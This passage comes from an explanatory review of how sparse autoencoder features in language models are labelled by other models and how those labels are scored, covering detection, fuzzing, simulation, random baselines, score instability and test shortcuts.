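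If labels described outputs well, we might expect SAEs with clearer features to be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this on 90 SAEs in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (October 2025). They trained five SAE designs at six levels of sparsity on each of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. Each SAE had about 16,000 features and took its input from a middle layer.

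The researchers measured interpretability by having a language model label features and then predict which new passages would activate them. They measured steering by amplifying 100 features from each SAE while the steered model followed written instructions. A judge gave each response 0 to 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of these three scores, which is low if any one of them is low.

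The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. At about 520 active features it was −0.22, which could easily be chance. Since the study compares averages for whole SAEs, it can't show whether a clearer feature steers better than a vaguer one in the same SAE.

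Choosing features by their effect on the output helps more. Arad and colleagues tried this on AxBench, a benchmark that scores steering methods on the same 0-to-2 scale. Dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (about 1.9 times) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (about 1.2 times). The paper's headline improvement of two to three times is relative to AxBench's published SAE scores, which were lower than the team's own unfiltered scores. The filtered averages also seem to leave out the concepts whose features were dropped. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

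Wang and colleagues proposed a different filter, which measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Averaged over the three models, the steering score was 0.149 without selection, 0.260 with Arad and colleagues' output score and 0.339 with the new filter. The new filter's result is about 30% higher than the output score's, although the paper reports 52.52%. The team also tested several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best, which may make the filter look better than it is. The filter doesn't measure which tokens become more likely, so it can find influential features but doesn't check their labels.

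After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and each SAE's percentage improvement in steering was −0.069, which the paper presents as a widening gap between interpretability and usefulness. But an SAE that already steers well has less room to improve, so this correlation doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the selected features.

Many steering methods still choose features by their activations, for example by picking those whose activations differ most between positive and negative reviews. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that ranking features this way misses useful ones. They made 32 sets, each with the top 50 features and 50 drawn at random from the next 100. Some of these sets steered Gemma-2-2B better than the top 100 features did. With 32 sets, a few would probably do better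 by luck, so this mainly suggests that the ranking separates features poorly beyond the first 50.

Liu and colleagues attribute the problem partly to feature splitting. Two features can have similar directions, and so similar effects on the output, but be active on different text. For example, a ranking based on strings with few digits could select the base64 feature for letters and miss the one for digits. They therefore add features whose directions are close to those of the features already selected. With one ranking method, this raised the success rate for making Llama-2-7B's output less toxic from 80.8% to 85.3%, but most of the gains on Gemma-2-2B were below one percentage point.

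## How do language models write and score labels?

At ten minutes per feature, one person would need about 680 hours to label the 4,096 features in run A/1, and the open SAEs for newer models have tens of millions. Researchers therefore use language models for most of the work. One model is given a feature's activating examples and writes a label. Another model, or the same one in a new session, is given only the label and predicts where the feature is active in other text. If the predictions are good, the label must be at least partly accurate.

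### The first version, for neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this loop at OpenAI in May 2023, five months before Anthropic's paper. They used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe the steps:

1. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly, with the activation at each token. GPT-4 wrote a short label.
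2. GPT-4 received the label and some new text, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. This step is called simulation.
3. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Suppose the true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6, and GPT-4 uses the label to predict 0, 0, 9, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.75, because GPT-4 predicts the first peak but misses the second. Predictions of 0, 0, 4, 0 and 3 would score 1, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale.

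The team also had a stricter test, which replaces the neuron's values with the predicted ones and measures how far GPT-2 XL's next-token probabilities move:

```
ablation score = 1 − (shift with predicted values) / (shift with the neuron held at its average)
```

A score of 1 means the replacement changes nothing, and 0 means the label is no more useful than the neuron's average value. This test takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly relied on correlation, which they found was a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the labels with higher scores, because GPT-4 might have been writing labels that only another copy of GPT-4 could use.

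The vast majority of the labels scored badly. OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports labels for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 of these labels, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. GPT-4's labels were also worse than the ones written by people. The average score in layer 10 was only 0.147, even on a test that mixed each neuron's strongest examples with random text. Later tests by Huang and colleagues showed that a high score did not guarantee that a label fit its neuron well.

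A low score can mean that GPT-4 missed the pattern or that the neuron has no short description. To separate these possibilities, Bills and colleagues looked for directions that would be easier to label. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to better match GPT-4's predictions, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, this raised the average score to 0.718. Some of the gain is expected because the procedure adjusts the direction to raise the score. Still, the result suggested that the low scores were at least partly due to the neurons themselves.

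### Claude 2 and the one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues ran the same loop on SAE features, with Claude 2 in both roles. The main difference was the choice of examples:

| Source of examples | For writing the label | For testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation interval | 10 | 6 |
| 12 other intervals, two examples from each | 24 | 24 |
| Random text | 5 | 10 |
| The feature's top tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |
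| Total | 49 | 60 |

The last group of examples makes the test much harder. For a feature that is active on "the" in text about machine learning, these passages contain "the" in other kinds of text. If Claude labelled the feature "the word 'the'", it would later predict high activations in all 20 test passages, although the feature should be inactive in most of them.

Claude's prompt also included the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most, and eight demonstrations in which people had reasoned their way to a label. The instructions were to give a short answer that did not list particular tokens. In a new session, Claude received the label and the 60 test examples in shuffled order. Each example had nine tokens, so Claude had to predict 540 activations, each on a scale from 0 to 9. The team had Claude predict them all in one response to save computation, though ideally they would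 have presented each example separately.

The score was the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the values instead of their size. If Claude gave every token the same value, the correlation was undefined and the team counted it as zero. Claude did significantly better on features than on neurons. Bills and colleagues' mix of top and random examples mainly tests whether a label distinguishes large activations from zero. Sampling from every interval also tests whether the label distinguishes weak activations from strong ones.

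The next-token test described earlier used the same labels. It covered 100 tokens per feature and left out the ten that the feature promotes most, because Claude had seen them when it wrote the label. Claude's average accuracy was 74% for features and 58% for neurons. The median was also 74% for features but only 53% for neurons, so a typical neuron label was barely better than chance, and a minority of better ones raised the average.

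Simulation becomes expensive at scale because the model makes a separate prediction for every feature at every token. Simulating 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens takes about 410 million predictions, which Bricken and colleagues estimated would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices.

### Detection, fuzzing and purity

Tests that take less compute check labels in less detail. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue that a label mainly needs to distinguish text where the feature is active from text where it isn't. An SAE feature is zero on nearly all tokens, so most of the variation in its values comes from whether it is active, and the exact strength matters less.

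In *detection*, a judge model is given the label and five short passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. In one of the paper's examples, the label is about the tight end position in American football, so the judge should accept a passage about "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

*Fuzzing* tests a label on individual tokens. It uses passages that activate the feature, with some tokens marked in each. In some passages, the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature is active, and in others they are random inactive tokens. The judge has to say which passages are marked correctly. With the football label, marks around "tight end" are correct, while marks around "about" are wrong even if the sentence is about football.

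van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare these tests with simulation and a fourth test, *purity*. For purity, a judge grades passages 0, 1 or 2 against the label without predicting any activations. The test then ranks the passages by the feature's true activation and checks whether the ones that fit the label come first, using a measure called average precision. To simplify, suppose each of five passages either fits or doesn't. If the first, second and fourth fit, the share of fitting passages down to each of those places is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, which averages 0.92. If the second, third and fourth fit, the shares are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the score falls to 0.64. Purity is therefore low if the feature's strongest activations are on text that the label doesn't cover.

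| Test | What the judge decides | Answers for 200 passages of 32 tokens | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How active is the feature at each token? | 6,400 | Wrong overall strength; false positives on kinds of text missing from the sample |
| Detection | Does this passage activate the feature? | 200 | Right passage, wrong token |
| Fuzzing | Are the marked tokens the right ones? | 200 | False positives in passages where the feature is inactive |
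| Purity | How well does this passage fit the label? | 200 | Right passage, wrong token; false positives on kinds of text missing from the sample |

A feature might be active on the word "field", but only in physics. The label "physics" could do well on detection if most of the physics passages in the test contain the word. Fuzzing would expose the mistake, because a judge given that label might accept a mark on any word in a physics passage. The label "the word 'field'" is too broad, but it passes fuzzing because it picks out the right token in every activating passage. It also passes detection if the inactive passages are random, because few of them will contain the word. A passage about a farmer's field would expose the error, which is why the Claude 2 test includes out-of-context examples.

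Paulo and colleagues compared scoring methods on 600 features from a Gemma 2 9B SAE. The rank correlation with simulation was 0.70 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection, which makes sense because fuzzing and simulation both depend on finding the right tokens. In a separate set of more than 500 features, a typical label scored about 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while random labels scored 0.51 on both. The labels contain information, but a typical one still leads the judge to a wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

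The paper also includes a test that uses no judge. A small model converts the label and the passages into lists of numbers, and the label scores well if its list is closer to those of passages that activate the feature than to those of passages that don't. The test is fast, but its scores have a rank correlation of only 0.33 with simulation scores.

Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them, and none of these tests suits them. For example, one feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. For such features, Paulo and colleagues propose *intervention scoring*. They have the model write text with and without the feature amplified, then measure how much more probability a judge model assigns to the label when given the amplified text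 instead of the ordinary text. A very strong intervention could make almost any feature look clear by forcing the same few words every time, so they compare scores only between interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount.

### Balanced accuracy and rare features

Plain accuracy is a poor score for a rare feature. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, a judge that always answers "inactive" is right 99.99% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this by giving active and inactive tokens equal weight:

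```
balanced accuracy = ½ × ( active tokens flagged / all active tokens
                        + inactive tokens not flagged / all inactive tokens )
```

Under balanced accuracy, a judge that always answers "inactive" scores 50%, the same as guessing. Paulo and colleagues get the same effect with plain accuracy by testing each feature on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, since the two measures are equal when the groups are the same size.

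But balanced accuracy can make a label look far more precise than it is. Suppose that a judge using the label flags every active token and also one in 1,000 of the inactive ones. In 10 million tokens, this gives:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 9,989,001 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of 100% and 99.9%, or 99.95%. Yet only 1,000 of the 10,999 flagged tokens activate the feature, so about 9% of the flags are right. The general formula is:

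```
share of flags that are right = r × p / ( r × p + e × (1 − p) )
```

Here p is the feature's density, r is the share of active tokens that the judge flags, and e is the share of inactive tokens that it wrongly flags. If p is 1 in 10,000 and r is 100%, e must be about 1 in 90,000 for 90% of the flags to be right.

A test with 100 inactive examples can't measure such a low error rate. A judge that makes one mistake in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of making none on the test, and the label then gets a perfect score. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random inactive text is a weak test for this reason. They suggest taking the inactive examples from features with similar directions, much like McCann's comparison of neighbouring features. For the physics feature, these examples would be more likely to include other technical uses of "field".

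Another option is to weight each test token by how common its kind is in real text. Bricken and colleagues tried this and called it importance scoring. Tokens from random passages get a weight of 1. Tokens from an activation interval get a weight equal to the feature's density times the share of its activations that fall in that interval. Most features in the one-layer model have densities between one in 1,000 and one in a million. For a feature with a density of one in 10,000, the 90 tokens from random passages have a combined weight of 90, while the other 450 tokens have a combined weight of less than 0.05.

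Under this weighting, the score depends almost entirely on text where the feature is inactive. A label can score well if it leads Claude to predict zero nearly everywhere, which favours labels that are too narrow. Even a few false positives lower the score sharply. Many features scored close to zero. A random sample is too small to provide much evidence about a rare feature, and a sample with extra activating examples provides little evidence about false positives. Reporting recall and precision separately therefore seems better than combining them in one score.

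### Current labelling tools

Paulo and colleagues released their code as a library called sae-auto-interp, which later became Delphi. The model that writes the label receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed after each passage. In one demonstration in the prompt, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the label is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

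The choice of passages changes the label. For one feature, the strongest examples produced a label about buffers that separate or protect things. Random activating examples produced a broader one that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, which raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. But for a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest examples produced the better label, which scored 0.89 on both tests. The random examples produced a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored little better than chance. Overall, sampling from all levels of activation worked slightly better, with a median fuzzing score of 0.77 compared with 0.73 for the strongest examples alone.

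A stronger labelling model didn't help much. Labels from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, scored about as well as those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and those written by a person. The prompts had been developed with Llama, so Claude might have done better with different ones. Using a smaller model as the judge lowered the scores.

Many of these labels are on Neuronpedia, including sets for SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The site has also collected labels from its users and scored them alongside the automatic ones. By 2024, some users were complaining about the scoring, and one wrote of "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points". Van der Ben and colleagues found that scores also depend on factors such as the test text and the random draw of examples.

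#### Several labels for one feature

A single phrase can't describe a feature that responds to several unrelated things. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that gives each neuron or SAE feature five labels. The method collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% by average activation, sorts them into five groups by content, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro label each group from its 20 strongest passages. If all five labels are alike, the feature probably has one meaning. OpenAI had described one GPT-2 XL neuron as "possibly monosemantic", but its PRISM labels include quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the articles "a" and "an".

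To test a label, the researchers generated text that fits it and measured how often the neuron was more active on that text than on ordinary text. Guessing would score 0.5. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five labels scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for the single labels from Bills and colleagues' method. Part of this gain comes from having five attempts, since the best of five labels taken from other neurons still scored 0.65. The average over all five correct labels was also 0.65, though each is meant to describe only part of what the neuron does.

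For SAE features, PRISM did not improve on single labels. Its best label scored 0.57 for GPT-2 small and 0.54 for Gemma, while single labels from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method scored 0.57 and 0.58. Kopf and colleagues take the low scores as further reason to doubt that SAEs make models easier to interpret. The scores could also be low because PRISM ranks passages by their average activation over 512 tokens, which might miss a feature that activates strongly on only one or two of them.

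#### Descriptions without a dictionary

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, produce descriptions without a dictionary of features. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the method uses two modified copies of the language model. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the model's internal state at one token and describes it in four or five short English fragments. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the state from that description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original. In tests on three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variation in the states of one layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model.

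A feature label describes what the feature's activating examples have in common across many texts, while the verbalizer describes everything it can about the state at a single token. The verbalizer doesn't divide that state into parts that a researcher could look for elsewhere, remove or amplify.

Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true. In principle, the verbalizer could write "Tuesday" for one state and "Wednesday" for another, and the reconstructor could learn to rebuild both. To keep the descriptions readable, Anthropic trained the verbalizer on Claude's summaries of the preceding text, then penalized it for drifting too far from that style. Neither step checks whether a particular statement is correct.

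Experiments on the original model can provide a separate check. In one case, the model was writing a rhyming couplet, and the description of its internal state at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed a state from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's internal state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

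## How far can automated label scores be trusted?

A high automated score usually means the label helps predict where a feature is active. Researchers also use these scores to argue that an SAE has found something the language model learned, and to rank features and SAEs. The evidence for those uses is much weaker.

### Features from models that learned nothing

Bricken and colleagues also ran their Claude 2 test on SAE features from the model with shuffled weights. These features had a higher median score than those from the real model. Many of them respond to a single token, such as "file", so a label like "the word 'file'" predicts nearly all of the feature's activations. A feature that responds to "the" in machine learning text is harder to describe in a short phrase, so its label tends to score lower. The real features received higher human ratings, although part of that gap came from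 the rubric.

The median also hides features that make no sense. In a made-up example, 60 of 100 shuffled features each respond to a single token and score 0.9, while the other 40 are unreadable and score 0.1. The median of all 100 is 0.9 and the mean is 0.58. If 100 real features all score 0.7, they all have usable labels and a higher mean, but their median is lower than that of the shuffled features.

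In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended this control to Pythia models of many sizes. They trained SAEs on ordinary models and on models whose weights they had randomized in several ways, such as drawing each weight from a bell curve. In many settings, label scores and reconstruction measures were similar for the random and trained models.

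A likely reason is that the text has structure even when the model has learned nothing. A random transformer still gives each token its own list of numbers, and the residual stream carries it forward. An SAE can therefore find a direction for "file" in a model that predicts text no better than chance.

A label such as "the word 'file'" can accurately describe a feature of a random model, but a good average score can't show that an SAE has recovered something the model learned to compute. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely reporting a random-model baseline and a measure of how abstract the features are. The abstractness measure matters because a trained model could match a random one on average score and still have features for mathematics or legal writing that the random one lacks.

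Another control keeps the language model unchanged and randomizes parts of the SAE. If the random version scores as well as the trained one, training those parts added little that the score measures. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs with random baselines. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a random language model shows how much readable structure exists without learning, while a random SAE shows how much of the score depends on the learned dictionary. Van der Ben and colleagues cite a related warning from Korznikov and colleagues that SAEs with good reconstruction and sparsity can still detect only a small share of the true features.

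### Scoring the same feature twice

A score is of little use for choosing features if it changes whenever someone repeats the test. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, aiming for about 250 features in each experiment. Gemini Flash normally wrote each label from the feature's ten strongest passages, and it judged every label by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. The team then changed one part of the procedure at a time:

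- They took the passages from four collections: the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and program code from GitHub.
- They made five random draws of ten passages from each feature's strongest 100, with a new label for each draw.
- They had GPT-4o-mini write the labels instead of Gemini Flash.
- They had Gemini Flash reword each label three times without changing its meaning.

To measure how consistent the scores were, they used the intraclass correlation:

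```
intraclass correlation = variation between features
                         / (variation between features + variation within features)
```

Variation within features is how much one feature's score changes from run to run. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that a feature's score in one run says almost nothing about its score in the next. In this invented example, three features have two possible sets of results in a second run:

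| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2, consistent | Run 2, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The average in run 2 is 0.5 for both the consistent and the inconsistent results, but the intraclass correlation with run 1 is 0.96 for the consistent results and −0.65 for the inconsistent ones. An estimate of this correlation can be negative when scores for the same feature differ more than scores for different features do.

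For Pythia-160M, the results were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Consistency values below 0.5 are conventionally considered poor, and values of at least 0.75 good. Rewording a label made fairly little difference, except in fuzzing. This result may be slightly too favourable because the same model wrote and judged the new wordings. Simulation and purity scores lost nearly all their consistency when new examples were drawn.

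The passages in the test seem to affect the scores more than small differences between labels do. For one Pythia feature, the five draws produced almost identical labels and a detection score of 0.65 every time, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Two runs that produce similar labels can therefore still get very different scores.

This is a serious problem for anyone who picks the best-scoring features for further study. After a new draw of examples, the top tens for simulation, detection and purity each overlapped with the earlier top ten about as little as two random selections would. Two random selections of ten from 250 features share 0.4 features on average. After a rewording, about nine of the top ten for simulation and detection on Apertus-8B stayed the same.

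#### How much of this comes from the test itself

Some of the instability probably arises because the detection test used only ten activating and ten inactive passages per feature. If a judge is right 70% of the time on both kinds of passage, the standard error of its score is about 0.10. With 100 passages of each kind, as in Paulo and colleagues' tests, it is about 0.03.

Fuzzing also barely worked in this setup. Average scores on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.53 to 0.57 across the collections and draws, and guessing would score 0.5. When nearly every label scores close to chance, the differences between features are mostly noise. Paulo and colleagues typically got fuzzing scores of about 0.76, so a better version of the test might also be more consistent.

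The simulation result, an intraclass correlation of −0.02, is harder to explain and may exaggerate how unreliable ordinary token-by-token simulation is. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Independent random draws for more than 200 features should give averages within a few hundredths of each other, so something probably changed for the whole run. The intraclass correlation used here counts such a shift as disagreement about every feature. Also, with the published prompt, the judge gives one number per passage, although the paper describes simulation as a prediction for each token.

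Some differences in scores between collections of text are legitimate. A feature for DNA may have no activating examples in a sample of program code, and a poor score there would not count against its label. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which they treat as two collections of general web text. The Pile also contains a lot of code and scientific writing, which weakens their argument.

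#### Comparing SAEs

The team's main conclusion is that choices about the test affect scores more than SAE design does. They compared three designs and estimated that SAE design accounted for 0–3% of the variation in scores in seven of the eight combinations of model and metric, and for 15% in detection on Apertus-8B. Text collections, draws, labelling models and wordings accounted for nearly all the rest.

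But this variation is in the scores of individual features, and comparisons of SAEs normally use averages. Random errors mostly cancel out when a few hundred scores are averaged. Average detection scores on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, even though the scores of individual features were inconsistent. Average simulation scores were less stable, so a comparison based on one draw could easily have given the wrong result.

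The choice of metric can also change the result. On Pythia-160M, a Matryoshka SAE and a standard SAE differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but by only 0.01 on fuzzing. A paper that reports one metric from one draw therefore provides little evidence that its SAE is more interpretable than another paper's.

### Scoring well without reading the label

A test can give the same scores every time and still be too easy. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for ways to get the right answers from the test's layout alone.

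Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results for an SAE on GPT-2 small. A typical test has 20 activating passages and five inactive ones, each with some tokens marked. Most passages are 17 tokens long, and Neuronpedia cuts the activating ones so that the strongest activation falls in the middle. In a random sample of 500 features, the strongest activation was on the ninth token in 91.3% of activating passages. A program can therefore judge passages without using the label or the text, by accepting any passage whose ninth token is marked.

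The number of marks is another clue. Inactive passages have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones have 1.9. Chen compared rules based on these clues with 1,001 stored runs by model judges:

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accept if the ninth token has a mark | 0.979 |
| Accept if the number of marks differs from the number on inactive passages | 0.969 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reading the label | 0.864 |
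| Llama 3.1 70B, reading the label | 0.812 |
| All stored judges, reading the label | 0.838 |

The figure of 0.979 depends on marks that Chen had to reconstruct, because Neuronpedia did not store which tokens had them. Chen rebuilt the marks from the program's code, but had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. A wrong guess would change only the positions of the marks in inactive passages. If those positions were random, 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would land on the ninth token about a fifth of the time, and the rule would wrongly accept those passages. Its balanced accuracy would then be 0.880, still above the judges' average, but it would beat the judges in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance. A wrong guess would not affect the rule based on the number of marks.

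#### Whether the judges used the clues

Judges may not use a clue that the test contains. To check whether three model judges followed the ninth-token rule, Chen looked at passages for the first 50 features in the SAE where the rule gives the wrong answer. The judges accepted nine, nine and ten of the 11 activating passages with no mark on the ninth token, and all three rejected the five inactive passages with a mark there. They showed no sign of following the rule, but 16 passages per judge is a small sample.

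It is less clear whether the judges used the number of marks. They did somewhat better on features where the rule based on that number also did well, with rank correlations of about 0.3. The judges may have used the number, or both they and the rule may do better on features that are active on only one or two tokens.

A program that is not given the label can score above 0.84 on the same test, so that score alone is not strong evidence that a judge understood the label, even if no judge used either clue.

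Other tools have similar problems. By default, the version of Delphi that Chen examined always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in an inactive passage, but marks that token in only 4.3% of activating ones. A rule that accepts a passage when the 25th token is unmarked scores 0.978. The tool also draws the labelling and test passages with the same random seed, so the labelling model has already seen ten of the 50 test examples for each feature. SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, avoids the clues from marks because it uses detection, which shows passages unmarked.

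#### Finding the right passage but not the right token

A different weakness of simulation is that a judge can get part of the score by recognizing which passages are active, without predicting which tokens activate the neuron. This is possible in OpenAI's tests for GPT-2 XL neurons because they mix the passages that activate a neuron most strongly with random ones.

Suppose a neuron's activations are 0, 0, 8 and 0 on the four tokens of one passage and zero on all four tokens of another. A judge predicts 2 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.38, even though the judge hasn't identified which token activates the neuron.

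Chen measured this effect on 400 of the neurons. Predicting each passage's true average at every token gave a mean correlation of 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. OpenAI's files list the five strongest passages first, and a simpler rule that predicted activity throughout those five also beat GPT-4, scoring 0.227. GPT-4 couldn't have used this shortcut because it did not see that order, but its score gives little evidence that it could find the right tokens.

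#### Removing the position clue

Chen then built a test without the position clue for 49 of the GPT-2 small features. For most features, it used ten passages of 64 tokens, five with a known activation at a random position and five chosen at random. Predicting activity at the same position in every passage scored at most 0.015, even when the position was chosen afterwards to give the best score.

The main judge was Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. It scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled labels. The passages were identical in both conditions, so the higher scores must have come from the labels. About 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from distinguishing tokens within a passage.

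The paper compares Jev, a commercial product, favourably with other judges, so any conflict of interest matters. Chen declares no affiliation with or funding from TypeSafe AI, the company behind Jev, and used the product through its public interface. The company does not disclose Jev's training data, but Chen computed the activations in the new test for this study, so they could not have been in that data.

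The position clue may raise scores more than it changes their order. Jev averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's original passages and scored lower on the new ones for 44 of the 49 features. The two sets of scores still had a rank correlation of 0.73, and a test planned in advance did not show that the clue had reordered the features. The new passages were longer and included a larger share of random text, so the clue may not explain the whole drop.

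Training a judge on such data is riskier than using an existing one. Chen trained a small model on the original passages to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. An identical model trained without labels scored 0.438, so most of the performance did not require a label. On the new passages, the score of the model trained with labels fell to 0.193.

### How closely model judges match people

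The best reason to trust a model judge is that people given the same task mostly agree with it. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the three annotators mentioned earlier with GPT-5-mini on 30 features from Gemma-2-2B. Each person made 450 predictions about whether new passages would activate a feature, and on average 97.3% of these matched GPT-5-mini's predictions.

The measured agreement includes agreement by chance, which can be high if most of the passages are inactive, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it. On a larger sample from the same kinds of SAE, GPT-5-mini was right about 92% of the time. If a person and a model were each right 92% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on only about 85% of passages. Agreement of 97.3% suggests that they tend to be wrong about the same passages. Those mistakes probably come from the examples or the features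 rather than from a weakness specific to the model. A judge can therefore agree closely with people and still be wrong about when a feature is active.

GPT-5-mini and the three people agreed less on the scores of individual features. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 depending on the person. Each feature had only 15 test passages and most scores were probably high, so one or two different answers could noticeably change a feature's rank. GPT-5-mini is therefore a good substitute for a person's yes-or-no answers, but less reliable for deciding which of two good features is clearer.

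Replacing the judge, GPT-5-mini, with the larger GPT-5 made little difference when Jin and colleagues repeated the scoring for five SAE designs. The correlation between the two models' scores was between 0.81 and 0.94, and both models ranked the designs in the same order. Both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that a judge from another company would not have. The top three designs' scores were also less than 0.01 apart, too close to tell reliably which design is best.

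All of this is consistent with Chen's results. People and models may both read a label carefully and answer sensibly on a test that a simple rule could pass without using the label. Agreement with people is evidence about how well the model judges labels, but we can tell how demanding the test is only by checking how well such a rule scores.

### Controls that make a score informative

The most useful control is to repeat the test with the wrong labels. If the score stays high, it comes from something other than the label. But randomly shuffled labels are easy to outscore, so a harder version uses the label of a similar feature, much like McCann's test. Likewise, Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey rates correct predictions on unseen passages as moderate evidence for a label, and stronger evidence requires difficult counterexamples and comparisons with similar features.

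The score also needs to beat the best rule that ignores the label. For rules that use only the marks in a fuzzing test, Chen gives an upper limit:

```
best balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + d)
```

Here d measures how differently the test marks activating and inactive passages. A description of the marks, such as "includes the ninth token", may fit a larger share of one group than of the other, and d is the largest such gap across all possible descriptions. If a description fits 95% of activating passages and 5% of inactive ones, d is at least 0.9 and a rule that uses only the marks can score at least 0.95. If every pattern of marks is equally common in both groups, d is 0 and no such rule can do better than guessing. A tool could make d 0 by copying the pattern of marks from a random activating passage onto each inactive one. Chen derived this method but did not build a test with it.

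In simulation scoring, cutting passages at random positions prevents the judge from using a token's position as a clue. Reporting the part of the score that comes from within passages shows whether the judge can find the right tokens.

Choosing individual features takes more repetition. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend scoring the same features on several random draws and using the results only if the intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the top features overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. Averaging the draws also helps. A standard result, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the reliability of an average of k runs:

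```
reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
```

Here r is the intraclass correlation for single runs. For detection on Pythia-160M, r was 0.18 across draws, so a researcher would need to average about 14 runs to reach 0.75, assuming that errors in different runs are independent. Larger tests should reduce the number of runs needed. If r is really zero, as it seemed to be for simulation in that study, averaging doesn't help, because the scores contain no stable differences between features.

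A model with random weights is the right control when a researcher claims that an SAE has found what a model learned. It is less relevant to whether a particular label is correct, because comparing the feature with similar ones tests that more directly.

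## Does a label still hold on text it was not drawn from?

Most labels are scored on passages much like the ones used to write them. But someone who reads the label "Hebrew text" will expect it to hold for text that nobody sampled, such as a Yiddish novel or a chat message that spells Hebrew words in Latin letters. Bricken and colleagues require that the feature descriptions in a good set of features make sense on varied data, including artificial or unusual text that someone writes to test them.

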